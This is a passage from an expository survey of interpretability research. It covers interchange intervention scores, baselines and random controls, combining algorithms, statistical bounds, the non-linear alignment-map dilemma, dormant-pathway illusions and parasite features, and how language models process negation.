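Many of the interchange experiments produced scores between chance and perfect. Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret such scores. If 70 per cent of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be a mostly correct description of the network, or a completely misleading one. We can't tell which from the percentage alone, because very different networks can produce the same score.

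### Four networks with the same score

Suppose a network labels 100 inputs correctly, and *lexrel* is "forward" for half of them and "reverse" for the other half. We swap a vector that we think holds *lexrel*. In each of these cases, about 70 per cent of the 10,000 ordered swaps give the answer that INFER predicts:

- *Agreement in one region.* Swaps among 63 of the inputs always succeed, and all other swaps succeed half the time. That makes 3,969 successes plus half of the remaining 6,031.
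- *Uniform noise.* Every swap has a 70 per cent chance of success, whichever inputs it involves.
- *A different variable.* The vector records whether the hypothesis word is a broad category term, which matches *lexrel* on 82 inputs. Another part of the network marks the other 18 as exceptions. A swap moves only the vector, so it succeeds when both inputs are regular or both are exceptions, which gives 82² + 18² = 7,048 successes.
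- *A vector that matters only sometimes.* Swaps work as predicted on 40 of the bases and have no effect on the other 60. Having no effect is correct half the time, so the total is 40 + 30 per cent.

| Case | All swaps (%) | Swaps that should change the answer (%) | Swaps that should not (%) | Largest consistent subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in one region | 70 | 70 | 70 | 63 |
| Uniform noise | 70 | 70 | 70 | about 9 |
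| A different variable | 70 | 70 | 70 | 82 |
| A vector that matters only sometimes | 70 | 40 | 100 | 50 |

The largest consistent subset occurs in the network where the vector doesn't hold *lexrel*. The two variables always match each other on the 82 regular inputs, so swaps among those inputs can't distinguish them. Only swaps involving the 18 exceptions show that the vector doesn't hold *lexrel*.

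*Bucketing the Good Apples* reports a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. The researchers trained it to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple facts about six symbols. At one location in the model, the IIA for the final answer was about 78 per cent. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, the groups differed in whether "A and B" was true, which suggested that the location held only C.

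We can check this explanation by calculating the score it predicts for such a location. Half the time, C is true in the source, and both the algorithm and the network output "true". When C is false, the algorithm takes the value of "A and B" from the source while the network takes it from the base, and their outputs agree in 10 cases out of 16. The expected score is therefore 50 + 31 = 81 per cent, close to the observed score.

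### What each measure hides

Scattered failures can make the largest consistent subset very small, as with the uniform noise above. *Bucketing the Good Apples* therefore accepts a group if at least 98 per cent of its pairs succeed in both directions.

Average IIA doesn't have this problem, but swaps that should change nothing can inflate it. The same study tried to isolate Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was only 14.3 per cent, but it rose to about 98 per cent within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within a group of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Replacing one English-speaking city's language with another's should leave the answer as "English", so swapping directions that the model never uses would score just as well.

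In 2021, Geiger and colleagues therefore calculated success rates for individual locations using only output-changing swaps. They required only one such swap in each consistent subset, so a subset can still be large mainly because of swaps that should leave the output unchanged.

Counting only the swaps that should change the answer can hide a different error. If there are two possible answers, a swap that always reverses the answer scores 100 per cent, even if it ignores the source's value. This happened in the polarity study when sources without a matching event reversed nearly every answer. To detect this, researchers also need the success rate for swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

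Doan and colleagues reported the lowest score over several controls. This score depends on which controls the researchers thought to include, and it tends to be too low when the samples are small. If a network's true score is 70 per cent on each of three controls, and researchers test each with 100 independent swaps, the lowest result will be about 66 per cent on average.

All of these measures use only the network's final answer. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a microprocessor and a small transformer. In six further experiments, they planted an error in an otherwise correct explanation. IIA detected two of the six errors, while their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six.

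The new measure also compares intermediate variables and adds noise to parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation. Versions without the noise missed two of the errors. The researchers designed the six experiments to expose such failures, so the results don't measure how often IIA misses errors in practice. In one experiment, however, the noise made the correct explanation look worse and the planted error harder to detect.

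An average can also hide an error that is rare but systematic. If an explanation is wrong on a share *p* of swaps, researchers need about 3/*p* random swaps for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it is wrong on 1 per cent of swaps, they need about 300. Méloux and colleagues confirmed on transformers of different sizes that the number needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

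### Baselines

A vector that the network doesn't use gets very different scores on different tasks. Pîslar and colleagues studied two tasks with GPT-2 small. In one, the model adds three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10. In the other, it evaluates Boolean expressions such as "not (*X* and not *Y*)". The table gives the scores that would result if the swap had no effect on a network that is otherwise always right, and if the network gave the same answer every time. Neither result is informative.

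| Task and variable | Swap with no effect (%) | Always the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoNLI, *lexrel* | 50 | 50 |
| Addition, *X* + *Y* | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Boolean logic, *X* | 75 | 50 |

On the Boolean task, changing *X* often leaves the answer the same, because "*X* and false" is false either way. An IIA of 70 per cent would therefore be strong evidence on the addition task, but on the Boolean task it would be lower than the score for a vector the model doesn't use.

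Swapping random directions gives an experimental estimate of this floor. A few random directions usually carry little of what the network uses, so they should score close to a swap with no effect. But this isn't a fair comparison for directions learned with DAS, which come from a search with thousands of tries at finding something that works. A stricter control is to run the same search with shuffled target answers or on an untrained network.

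*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls of this type. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once. Methods for explaining neural networks can likewise produce plausible findings on networks with random weights.

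The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis, including any search for the best location, on a set of randomised networks. If the real network scores higher than all of 20 randomised ones, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper calls this a low bar, since an untrained network can't do the task. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, a BERT model with its normal pretraining but no fine-tuning on the task, so any difference from it must come from the fine-tuning.

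### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues propose describing a network with several algorithms, each responsible for some of the inputs. They call the result a combined causal model. Their illustration for the addition task divides the inputs by the size of *X*:

- If *X* is at most 3, add *X* and *Y* first. For 2, 5, 4, the intermediate value is 7 and the output is 11.
- If *X* is from 4 to 6, add *Y* and *Z* first. For 5, 5, 4, the intermediate value is 9 and the output is 14.
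- If *X* is above 6, produce the total in one step. For 8, 5, 4, the output is 17, with no claim about how the network got there.

The one-step algorithm is trivial because any network that gives the right answers fits it. Pîslar and colleagues use it for inputs they can't explain. They then score a combined model on *faithfulness*, the IIA of each algorithm on the inputs assigned to it, and *strength*, the share of inputs assigned a non-trivial algorithm.

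There is a trade-off between the two. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength. Assigning every input to "add *X* and *Y* first" gives full strength, but faithfulness is then only as high as that algorithm's overall IIA. The researchers choose a minimum faithfulness and look for the strongest combination that meets it:

1. For each algorithm, test all pairs of inputs. Give a pair a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one and 0 if it succeeds in neither.
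2. Rank the inputs by how many others they are connected to. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average weight meets the minimum.
3. Find the algorithm with the largest group and assign those inputs to it.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, and give whatever is left at the end to the trivial algorithm.

Their worked example has eight inputs and a minimum of 40 per cent. One algorithm gets five inputs, with an average weight of 0.45. The other algorithm fails on every pair of the remaining three, so these go to the trivial algorithm, and the strength is 62 per cent.

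If the minimum is 100 per cent, each group is a consistent subset. A lower minimum allows scattered failures, so this method can describe an approximate match across many inputs that a search for consistent subsets would miss.

### Addition and Boolean logic in GPT-2 small

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added perfectly, then used DAS to look for each algorithm's intermediate value at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could find *X*, *Y* and *Z* separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, all the non-trivial algorithms had middling scores that changed gradually, so the model didn't switch from three separate numbers to a partial sum at any single layer. Of the partial sums, *X* + *Y* scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use *X*, but not yet *Z*, when it reaches *Y*.

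Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The intermediate scores don't establish this, because uniform noise would produce them too. Large groups of inputs with high faithfulness are better evidence, because they are hard to get by accident on this task. An unused vector could give each algorithm a fully faithful group of only 100 of the 1,000 inputs.

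At layer 7, combinations were stronger than single algorithms when the minimum faithfulness was 90 per cent or more, but the advantage disappeared at 80 per cent. Combinations could not have been weaker, because each added algorithm is given some of the inputs left over and so can only increase the number explained. The result should therefore be judged by how much an added algorithm contributes compared with a baseline.

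Such a comparison weakens the result for Boolean logic considerably. At layer 10, single algorithms explained at most 50 per cent of the 64 possible inputs with full faithfulness, while combinations explained 75 per cent and, in one case, 88 per cent.

Suppose the swapped vector had no effect on the network's output. The algorithm that stores *X* would still succeed on every swap among the 32 inputs where *X* has the same value (50 per cent of the total). A second algorithm, which stores the result of applying the first "not" (if there is one) to *X*, could then explain half of the remaining 32, bringing the total to 75 per cent. The combination that reached 88 per cent explained 56 inputs, only eight more than two algorithms could explain if the vector had no effect.

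GPT-2 may still have used the directions in question, but Pîslar and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Without one, most of the Boolean figures don't show that the model used the variables.

### Choosing the subset after seeing the results

With a flexible enough division of the inputs, any algorithm can be made to fit any network that answers correctly. In the extreme case where each input has its own group, the only swap in each group would replace a vector with itself, so every algorithm would have perfect faithfulness and full strength.

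Selection can mislead well before that point. Suppose each swap among 1,000 inputs succeeds at random 70 per cent of the time. There are so many ways to choose 100 of the inputs that at least one group of 100 will almost certainly have a success rate of 80 per cent among its own swaps. A greedy search might find only smaller groups with that rate, but they would be equally meaningless.

Pîslar and colleagues choose their groups and measure faithfulness on the same swaps, so their scores include some of this effect. They also test swaps only within groups. With two groups of 500 inputs each, that leaves out half of all swaps, including those that would show whether the model uses separate variables for the two groups.

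One safeguard is to choose the groups using some of the swaps and measure faithfulness on the rest. In the random example, success in the chosen group would fall to about 70 per cent on the held-out swaps, whereas a real region of agreement would keep its high score. Holding out whole inputs is a stricter test, but it requires a rule for assigning new inputs to groups.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* includes a test of this type, in which Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24 per cent of pairs. The successful group was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one.

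The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which group new questions belong to. A rule based only on position selected questions with an IIA of 90 per cent, while a classifier that used features of the model's internal vectors selected questions with an IIA of 98 per cent. The successful group includes several positions, so many of its swaps should change the answer, unlike swaps among English-speaking cities.

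This division is also more credible because the researchers had reason to expect these groups before they built them. An earlier study had found that the hypothesis worked at the ends of the list and failed in the middle. For MoNLI, researchers could similarly decide in advance to compare animals with objects, or examples with and without "not". If they have no such expectation, the groups should at least have a meaning that someone could use to sort new inputs. A description invented afterwards is weaker evidence, because people can find a theme in almost any list.

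### Statistical tests

Even when researchers fix the subset in advance, a score from a sample of swaps is uncertain. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies standard statistical methods to this problem. If researchers decide beforehand to test *n* independently drawn swaps, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true IIA is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

of the measured one. For 95 per cent confidence and a margin of five points, *n* is 738. This guarantee no longer holds if researchers keep checking the score and stop when they like it. Asiaee therefore also uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest version has a margin of about 11 points after 738 swaps. A more sophisticated version, which becomes narrower when the results vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to confirm high scores in Asiaee's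 experiments.

Choosing the best of several candidates requires a further correction, so Asiaee divides δ by the number of candidates. With the 36 locations in the MoNLI experiment, a five-point margin would take about 1,450 swaps per location. This correction is impractical for subsets of inputs chosen afterwards, because 1,000 inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Using held-out data is simpler in that case. The formula also assumes that swaps are independent, but testing every pair in a fixed set reuses the same inputs. A million swaps among 1,000 inputs use each input about 2,000 times, so they are less informative about new inputs than a million independent swaps.

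These intervals describe how precisely researchers have measured a score, but Asiaee notes that they don't show whether the score captures the network's actual mechanism. The score also depends on which swaps the researchers choose. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each of those units had a 10 per cent chance of being part of a swap, and 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

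## Whether agreement singles out one algorithm

Even if a network matches one algorithm on every swap, it may match another equally well. Suppose a network adds three numbers by copying the inputs *x*, *y* and *z* into three internal units, then summing all three in one step. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 6, 8. Replacing the first two units' values with those from the source gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as expected from an algorithm that adds *x* and *y* first. Replacing the last two gives 1 + 6 + 8 = 15, as expected from an algorithm that adds *y* and *z* first. The network matches both algorithms on every such swap, although it never computes either partial sum.

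This only requires letting two units together represent one variable. BERT may be a similar case, since the directions that seemed to encode *lexrel* turned out to encode the identities of the two words.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that several algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between two causal models is, in general, not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

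Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stronger relation than matching responses to interventions. It also requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to a piece of the network's computation. The adding network appears to meet this standard for both algorithms, because copying *x* and *y* fixes their sum and the output depends only on that sum and *z*. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples meet it.

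### The non-linear representation dilemma

The problem gets much worse when researchers allow more complicated alignments. DAS swaps directions, so it can only find variables that a network stores linearly. Under the general definition of causal abstraction, a researcher can apply any reversible function, linear or not, to a network's vector, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then apply the function in reverse. This function is called an alignment map.

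Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
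- The network answers every input correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. The researchers also proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second one with probability 1.

For an algorithm with a single variable, the proof works roughly like this:

1. Give every internal state that an input can produce its own code, a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the input.
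2. Let the first number stand for the algorithm's variable. Because it identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.
3. Swap the first number between two inputs. The result is a mixed code that no input produces by itself.
4. Work out the algorithm's output for this base and source, choose an internal state that makes the network give that output, and define the reverse map so that the mixed code leads to that state.

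The third condition guarantees that a suitable state exists. Tiny changes to that state don't alter the answer, so there are infinitely many suitable states, enough for every mixed code to have its own.

Suppose the code is (0.1, 0.1) for the example with "not tree" and "not elm", and (0.2, 0.2) for the one with "pug" and "dog". Replacing the first number of the first code with that of the second gives (0.2, 0.1). INFER predicts "neutral" for this swap, so the map sends (0.2, 0.1) to a state from which BERT outputs "neutral". The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and BERT only converts the state the map selects into an answer.

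The same construction works if BERT has memorised every word pair, and also if the researcher replaces INFER with a patchwork of local rules that gives the same labels. So if the maps are unrestricted, perfect agreement can't distinguish INFER from any other algorithm that labels every example correctly.

Sutter and colleagues call this choice of maps a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores in another form, but if they allow every map, success is uninformative. No principle determines which maps to allow between these extremes. Probing has the same problem.

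### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with linear maps.

They began with a small network of three layers with 16 units each. Given two pairs of objects, it had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no otherwise. The IIA for the expected algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent.

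However, the maps did not make every algorithm fit. One candidate, which only copied the first object into a variable and then computed the answer, had an IIA of around 50 per cent with every type of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were not powerful enough, because the network's states seemed to contain the object's identity.

One experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In one test text, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the last sentence breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", which the model had to complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name.

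Of the four models tested, which had from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps gave an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores before, at and after that point. Linear maps gave near-perfect scores only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with its accuracy.

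The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. Their scores are possible because a swap creates a mixed code, for which the map can supply the right answer. When the base and source are the same input, the code doesn't change, so the model gives its usual wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues included this case in their 2020 condition for BERT, so an untrained model would fail that condition. But the check can't detect a trained model that gets the right answers in some other way.

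When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the linear map scored reasonably well.

### Networks with a known algorithm

To find out whether a method picks the right algorithm, researchers need a network whose algorithm they already know. Sutter and colleagues made such networks with interchange intervention training. Each input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. Two algorithms always give the same answer:

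- *And-Or-And* checks whether the first and second pairs both match, and whether the second and third both match. It then answers "true" if either check succeeds.
- *And-Or* checks whether the second pair matches, and whether at least one of the others does. It then answers "true" if both checks succeed.

The researchers trained some networks to follow one algorithm and some to follow the other, then searched for both algorithms in each. These are the approximate scores for the layer where the training had placed the variables:

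| Network trained to follow | Algorithm tested | IIA with linear maps (%) | IIA with non-linear maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100 | near 100 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75 | near 100 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100 | 100 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65 | 100 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, while non-linear maps did not distinguish the two algorithms. This is good evidence for preferring linear maps, but the conditions were favourable because training had put each variable in its own block of neurons.

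A score between 65 and 75 per cent is weak evidence that a network follows an algorithm, even on only most inputs. Half of the interventions were meant to change the answer, so a swap with no effect would score about 50 per cent, and a linear map can evidently reach 65 or 75 per cent for an algorithm that the network was not trained to follow.

### Does a rock implement every automaton?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem long before researchers began to look inside language models. They argued that if "implementing a program" is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object implements almost any program. For example, a rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms and cools. If we pair its first state with an automaton's first state, its second with the automaton's second, and so on, the rock counts as implementing the automaton.

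David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires more structure. The automaton's states should have several parts, each realised by its own part of the physical system. The causal relations between the physical parts should match those between the automaton's parts, including what would have happened if a part had been in a different state.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this idea using the theory of interventions. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if researchers can redescribe the system with new variables, group those variables, and obtain the algorithm as a causal abstraction. They leave open which redescriptions to allow. They recognise that the theorem is an even stronger version of the old puzzle, because it holds despite the causal requirements that were supposed to solve that puzzle.

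They illustrate the difficulty with a circuit that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and answers 1 if the two results agree. In the circuit, unit D1 checks the first pair, but no unit checks the last pair. Instead, D2 computes the whole answer from all four inputs at once, and the output copies D2.

A researcher can still define a variable, B2, that is 1 if D1 and D2 agree and 0 if they don't. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which correctly indicates that the last pair differs. The definition works for all 16 possible inputs.

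Suppose the researcher wants to set the result for the first pair to 0 and leave B2 unchanged. D1 must change to 0, and D2 must change to 1 so that they still disagree. The output is then 1, as the algorithm predicts, but the researcher has written that answer into D2, which the circuit simply copies.

Geiger and colleagues accept that even this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the redescription lets researchers control the circuit reliably in the algorithm's terms and change one variable without disturbing the others. But they deny that every implementation in this sense gives a good explanation. Researchers usually want to explain the behaviour they have observed and also to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training.

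For example, a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces may have learned the general algorithm. If so, the child should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, as long as they can tell the two directions apart. A child who can tell them apart but still fails has learned something narrower.

Geiger and colleagues argue for linear maps on the grounds that later parts of a network can easily read information stored along a direction, so a variable found there is more likely to be one the network itself uses. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that researchers had shown to be stored non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some variables that way. They don't make linearity part of the definition, and they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

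They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear methods to locate variables and found that these helped predict how a model would perform on altered tasks. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered versions give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

### How far generalisation answers the theorem

Geiger and colleagues distinguish implementation, which may be trivial, from explanation, which must predict something. Their reply doesn't refute the theorem, and they don't intend it to. The experiment with new names supports their distinction, because the map for the untrained model failed when the names changed.

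Geiger and colleagues also mention that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of network learned near-perfect maps for most of the other algorithms. The difficulty of learning a map therefore does little to rule out other algorithms.

More importantly, a map can generalise and still supply a step that the network lacks. The rule "D1 and D2 agree" works for every input to the circuit, so testing more inputs would never reveal that the circuit doesn't check the last pair. Likewise, Sutter and colleagues tested their maps for And-Or-And and And-Or on newly generated inputs, and the non-linear maps still matched the wrong algorithm. Generalisation rules out maps that only store answers for particular inputs, but not maps that have learned part of the algorithm.

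Restricting the search to linear maps would exclude the circuit's redescription, which is not linear, and testing on held-out words or names would exclude a memorised map. Neither precaution helps with the network that adds three numbers, because its two alignments are as simple as possible and work for every input. To show that this network doesn't compute *x* + *y*, researchers have to look inside the units and find that *x* and *y* are still separate. Geiger and colleagues' second search did this for the words in BERT.

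### Dormant pathways

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described an "interpretability illusion", in which swapping activations along a direction changes a network's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Suppose a vector contains two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first is 1 when *lexrel* is "forward" and −1 when it is "reverse", but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every normal input, but if it were positive, later layers would act as if *lexrel* were "forward". Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal direction is (1, 1), so a DAS swap along that direction changes the base to (0, 1). This makes *b* positive, and the answer changes as INFER predicts, even though the network uses neither number to find *lexrel* on normal inputs.

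Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction is not necessarily wrong just because part of it has no effect on later layers. Geiger is also an author of the paper they were replying to. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise the argument in *Parasite Features* (2026), a network may store a real variable at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore.

Changing the example shows this. Suppose the vector is (1, 1) for "forward" and (−1, −1) for "reverse", and later layers read only *b*. The network now really stores *lexrel* along the diagonal, although later layers never read half of it. Swapping *b* alone distinguishes the two cases, because it changes the answer here but does nothing in the illusion, where *b* is 0 in both the base and the source. Both sides are therefore partly right. A successful swap along the diagonal is consistent with either case, and the use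 of an ignored direction doesn't show which one it is.

In the illusion, the swap also produces (0, 1), which no normal input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied such cases more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Some are harmless, because the vector is unusual only in ways that don't affect later layers. They call the others pernicious, because the unusual vector activates pathways that are otherwise inactive. As a remedy, they add a penalty when learning the intervention, so that swapped vectors stay close to ones the network produces naturally.

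That should help with dormant pathways, but Sutter and colleagues point out that a misleading swap can also produce a state that the network does reach on other inputs. If *b* were sometimes positive for an unrelated reason, (0, 1) might not look unusual.

### Parasite features and the carried digit

Sutter and colleagues (November 2026) extend the problem to pathways that the network normally uses. They call the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that controls the output, but the two directions can be unrelated.

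They proved that an invertible linear map can join two such directions if the groups of inputs are separated clearly enough, with little scatter within each group. They proved a similar result, under stricter conditions, for rotations, the maps that DAS uses. The example with *a* and *b* shows why rotations are more limited. With a rotation, swapping along a single direction can move *b* by at most half the distance between the inputs along *a*, whereas a general linear map can stretch that movement as far as necessary.

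The researchers first tried a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia 1B, they learned a map under which swapping the subject's gender pushed the model towards "is" or "are". The map was a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on two of the resulting numbers. The result shows that a strong effect under intervention doesn't prove that the model uses the variable in question.

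Sutter and colleagues' other case is the carried digit in two-digit addition, one of the variables in MIB, the 2025 benchmark. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, for instance, should change the answer from 91 to 81. DAS had little success locating the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but with the slightly more flexible map they could control the tens digit much more reliably.

Three checks suggest that the model does not use this feature to add:

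- The researchers moved examples to many different points in the two-dimensional space they had found. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. For a real variable, subject–verb number agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.
- Deleting both dimensions reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1. With random digits, about 45 per cent of problems need a carry, so losing it should do far more damage.
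- The same separation between problems with and without a carry could be used to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying never does.

The deletion result isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Llama might also store a variable for the carry non-linearly, and the checks don't rule this out. But they do show that neither a low score from DAS nor a high score from a more flexible map is enough to establish whether a variable is present.

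RAVEL checks that changing a city's continent does not also change its language. This detects directions that carry information about more than the continent, but it would not detect a dormant pathway that affects only the continent, because the language would stay the same whether or not the model normally used that pathway.

It is therefore important to also test whether a model depends on the directions. The polarity directions that Doan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini did much better on such a test than Llama's carry feature.

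Researchers could apply the same test to BERT on MoNLI by replacing its values along the 256 directions for *lexrel* with the values from randomly chosen examples. If BERT's answers depend on these directions as INFER predicts, accuracy should fall to about 50 per cent, because half of the replacements would reverse the relation. Replacing the values along 256 random directions instead would show how much of that fall comes from disturbing a third of the vector.

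## When behaviour and internal structure disagree

A model can answer systematically without the internal structure researchers expected, or have some of that structure and still answer wrongly. The meaning of such a mismatch depends on the test as well as the model. Vegner and colleagues therefore ask both whether a model passes a test and whether passing requires systematic recombination.

| Does passing require systematicity? | Result | What follows about the model's representations |
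|---|---|---|
| No | pass or fail | nothing either way |
| Yes | pass | they should be systematic, if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right |
| Yes | fail | they are not systematic, or they are and the model doesn't use them |

The middle row relies on a philosophical argument. According to Vegner and colleagues, a model that passed a demanding test without systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which would be a theoretical breakthrough.

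The bottom row is ambiguous because one part of a network may undo what another part computes. Vegner and colleagues cite a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained in 2024 on a task with hidden variables that could be recombined. The variables could be decoded from the model's activations, but it didn't use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

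It is often hard to tell which row applies. Sun and colleagues found in 2023 that datasets meant to test the same kind of generalisation ranked the same modelling approaches differently, so some of those datasets probably measure something else.

### Wrong answers despite a working mechanism

Negation is a detailed example of structure that a model has but often fails to use. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, giving 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation word. For example, "An animal that is an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog" rather than "mammal", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should continue with "mammal" rather than "frog". A model was right if it scored the correct word higher than the other.

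The researchers also measured whether adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction. Suppose "frog" leads "mammal" by five points in the first prompt and by one point in the second. The model gets the negated prompt wrong, but the scores have moved towards "mammal", so the pair counts as a correct shift.

| Model | Right without negation (%) | Right with negation (%) | Correct shift (%) | Right with negation, late attention disabled (%) |
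|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The shifts can be very small, so on their own they are weak evidence that the models understand negation. An extra word might also weaken a strong preference for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

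The last column is more informative. It comes from an experiment that restricted attention, the part of each layer that copies information between tokens. From a chosen layer onwards, each token could draw only on itself and on the marker at the start of the text. The change was fairly mild, since the last token already gave 64 to 80 per cent of its attention to those two places. Accuracy with negation rose in all six models, while accuracy without it was almost unaffected at the best layer. If the change had only made the answers more random, both scores would have moved towards 50 per cent.

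Zhou and colleagues conclude that late attention heads promote words associated with the named category, such as "frog" for "amphibian", even when the prompt negates it. Disabling these heads removed between a fifth and two-fifths of the errors, so most errors have some other cause or need a more precise repair. These measured gains are also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they tested it on. For the two Qwen models, the gain was only about 13 of the 162 questions.

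OLMo 2's training history suggests that scores near 50 per cent reflect a bias rather than guessing. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, even though its preferences shifted in the right direction early on. If the model had simply not yet learned about negation, its accuracy would not be expected to fall first.

### Construction and suppression

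A model could arrive at "mammal" in two ways. Under suppression, it brings up a range of animals and lowers the scores of the amphibians. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" and uses that to raise the scores of suitable words. Zhou and colleagues found evidence for both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in several steps:

1. Early attention copies information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector above that word whether the prompt was negated.
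2. Attention around layer 14 carries the combined information to the end of the prompt. Disabling it there sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. Disabling attention around layer 17 raised accuracy, so the helpful and harmful heads are only a few layers apart.
3. The output of the middle layers raises words that fit the negated phrase. For "not a gas" it raised "solid", and for "not in Asia" it raised "America".
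4. Later layers turn this into an answer. When the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, one internal feature raised "Windows" and ".exe".

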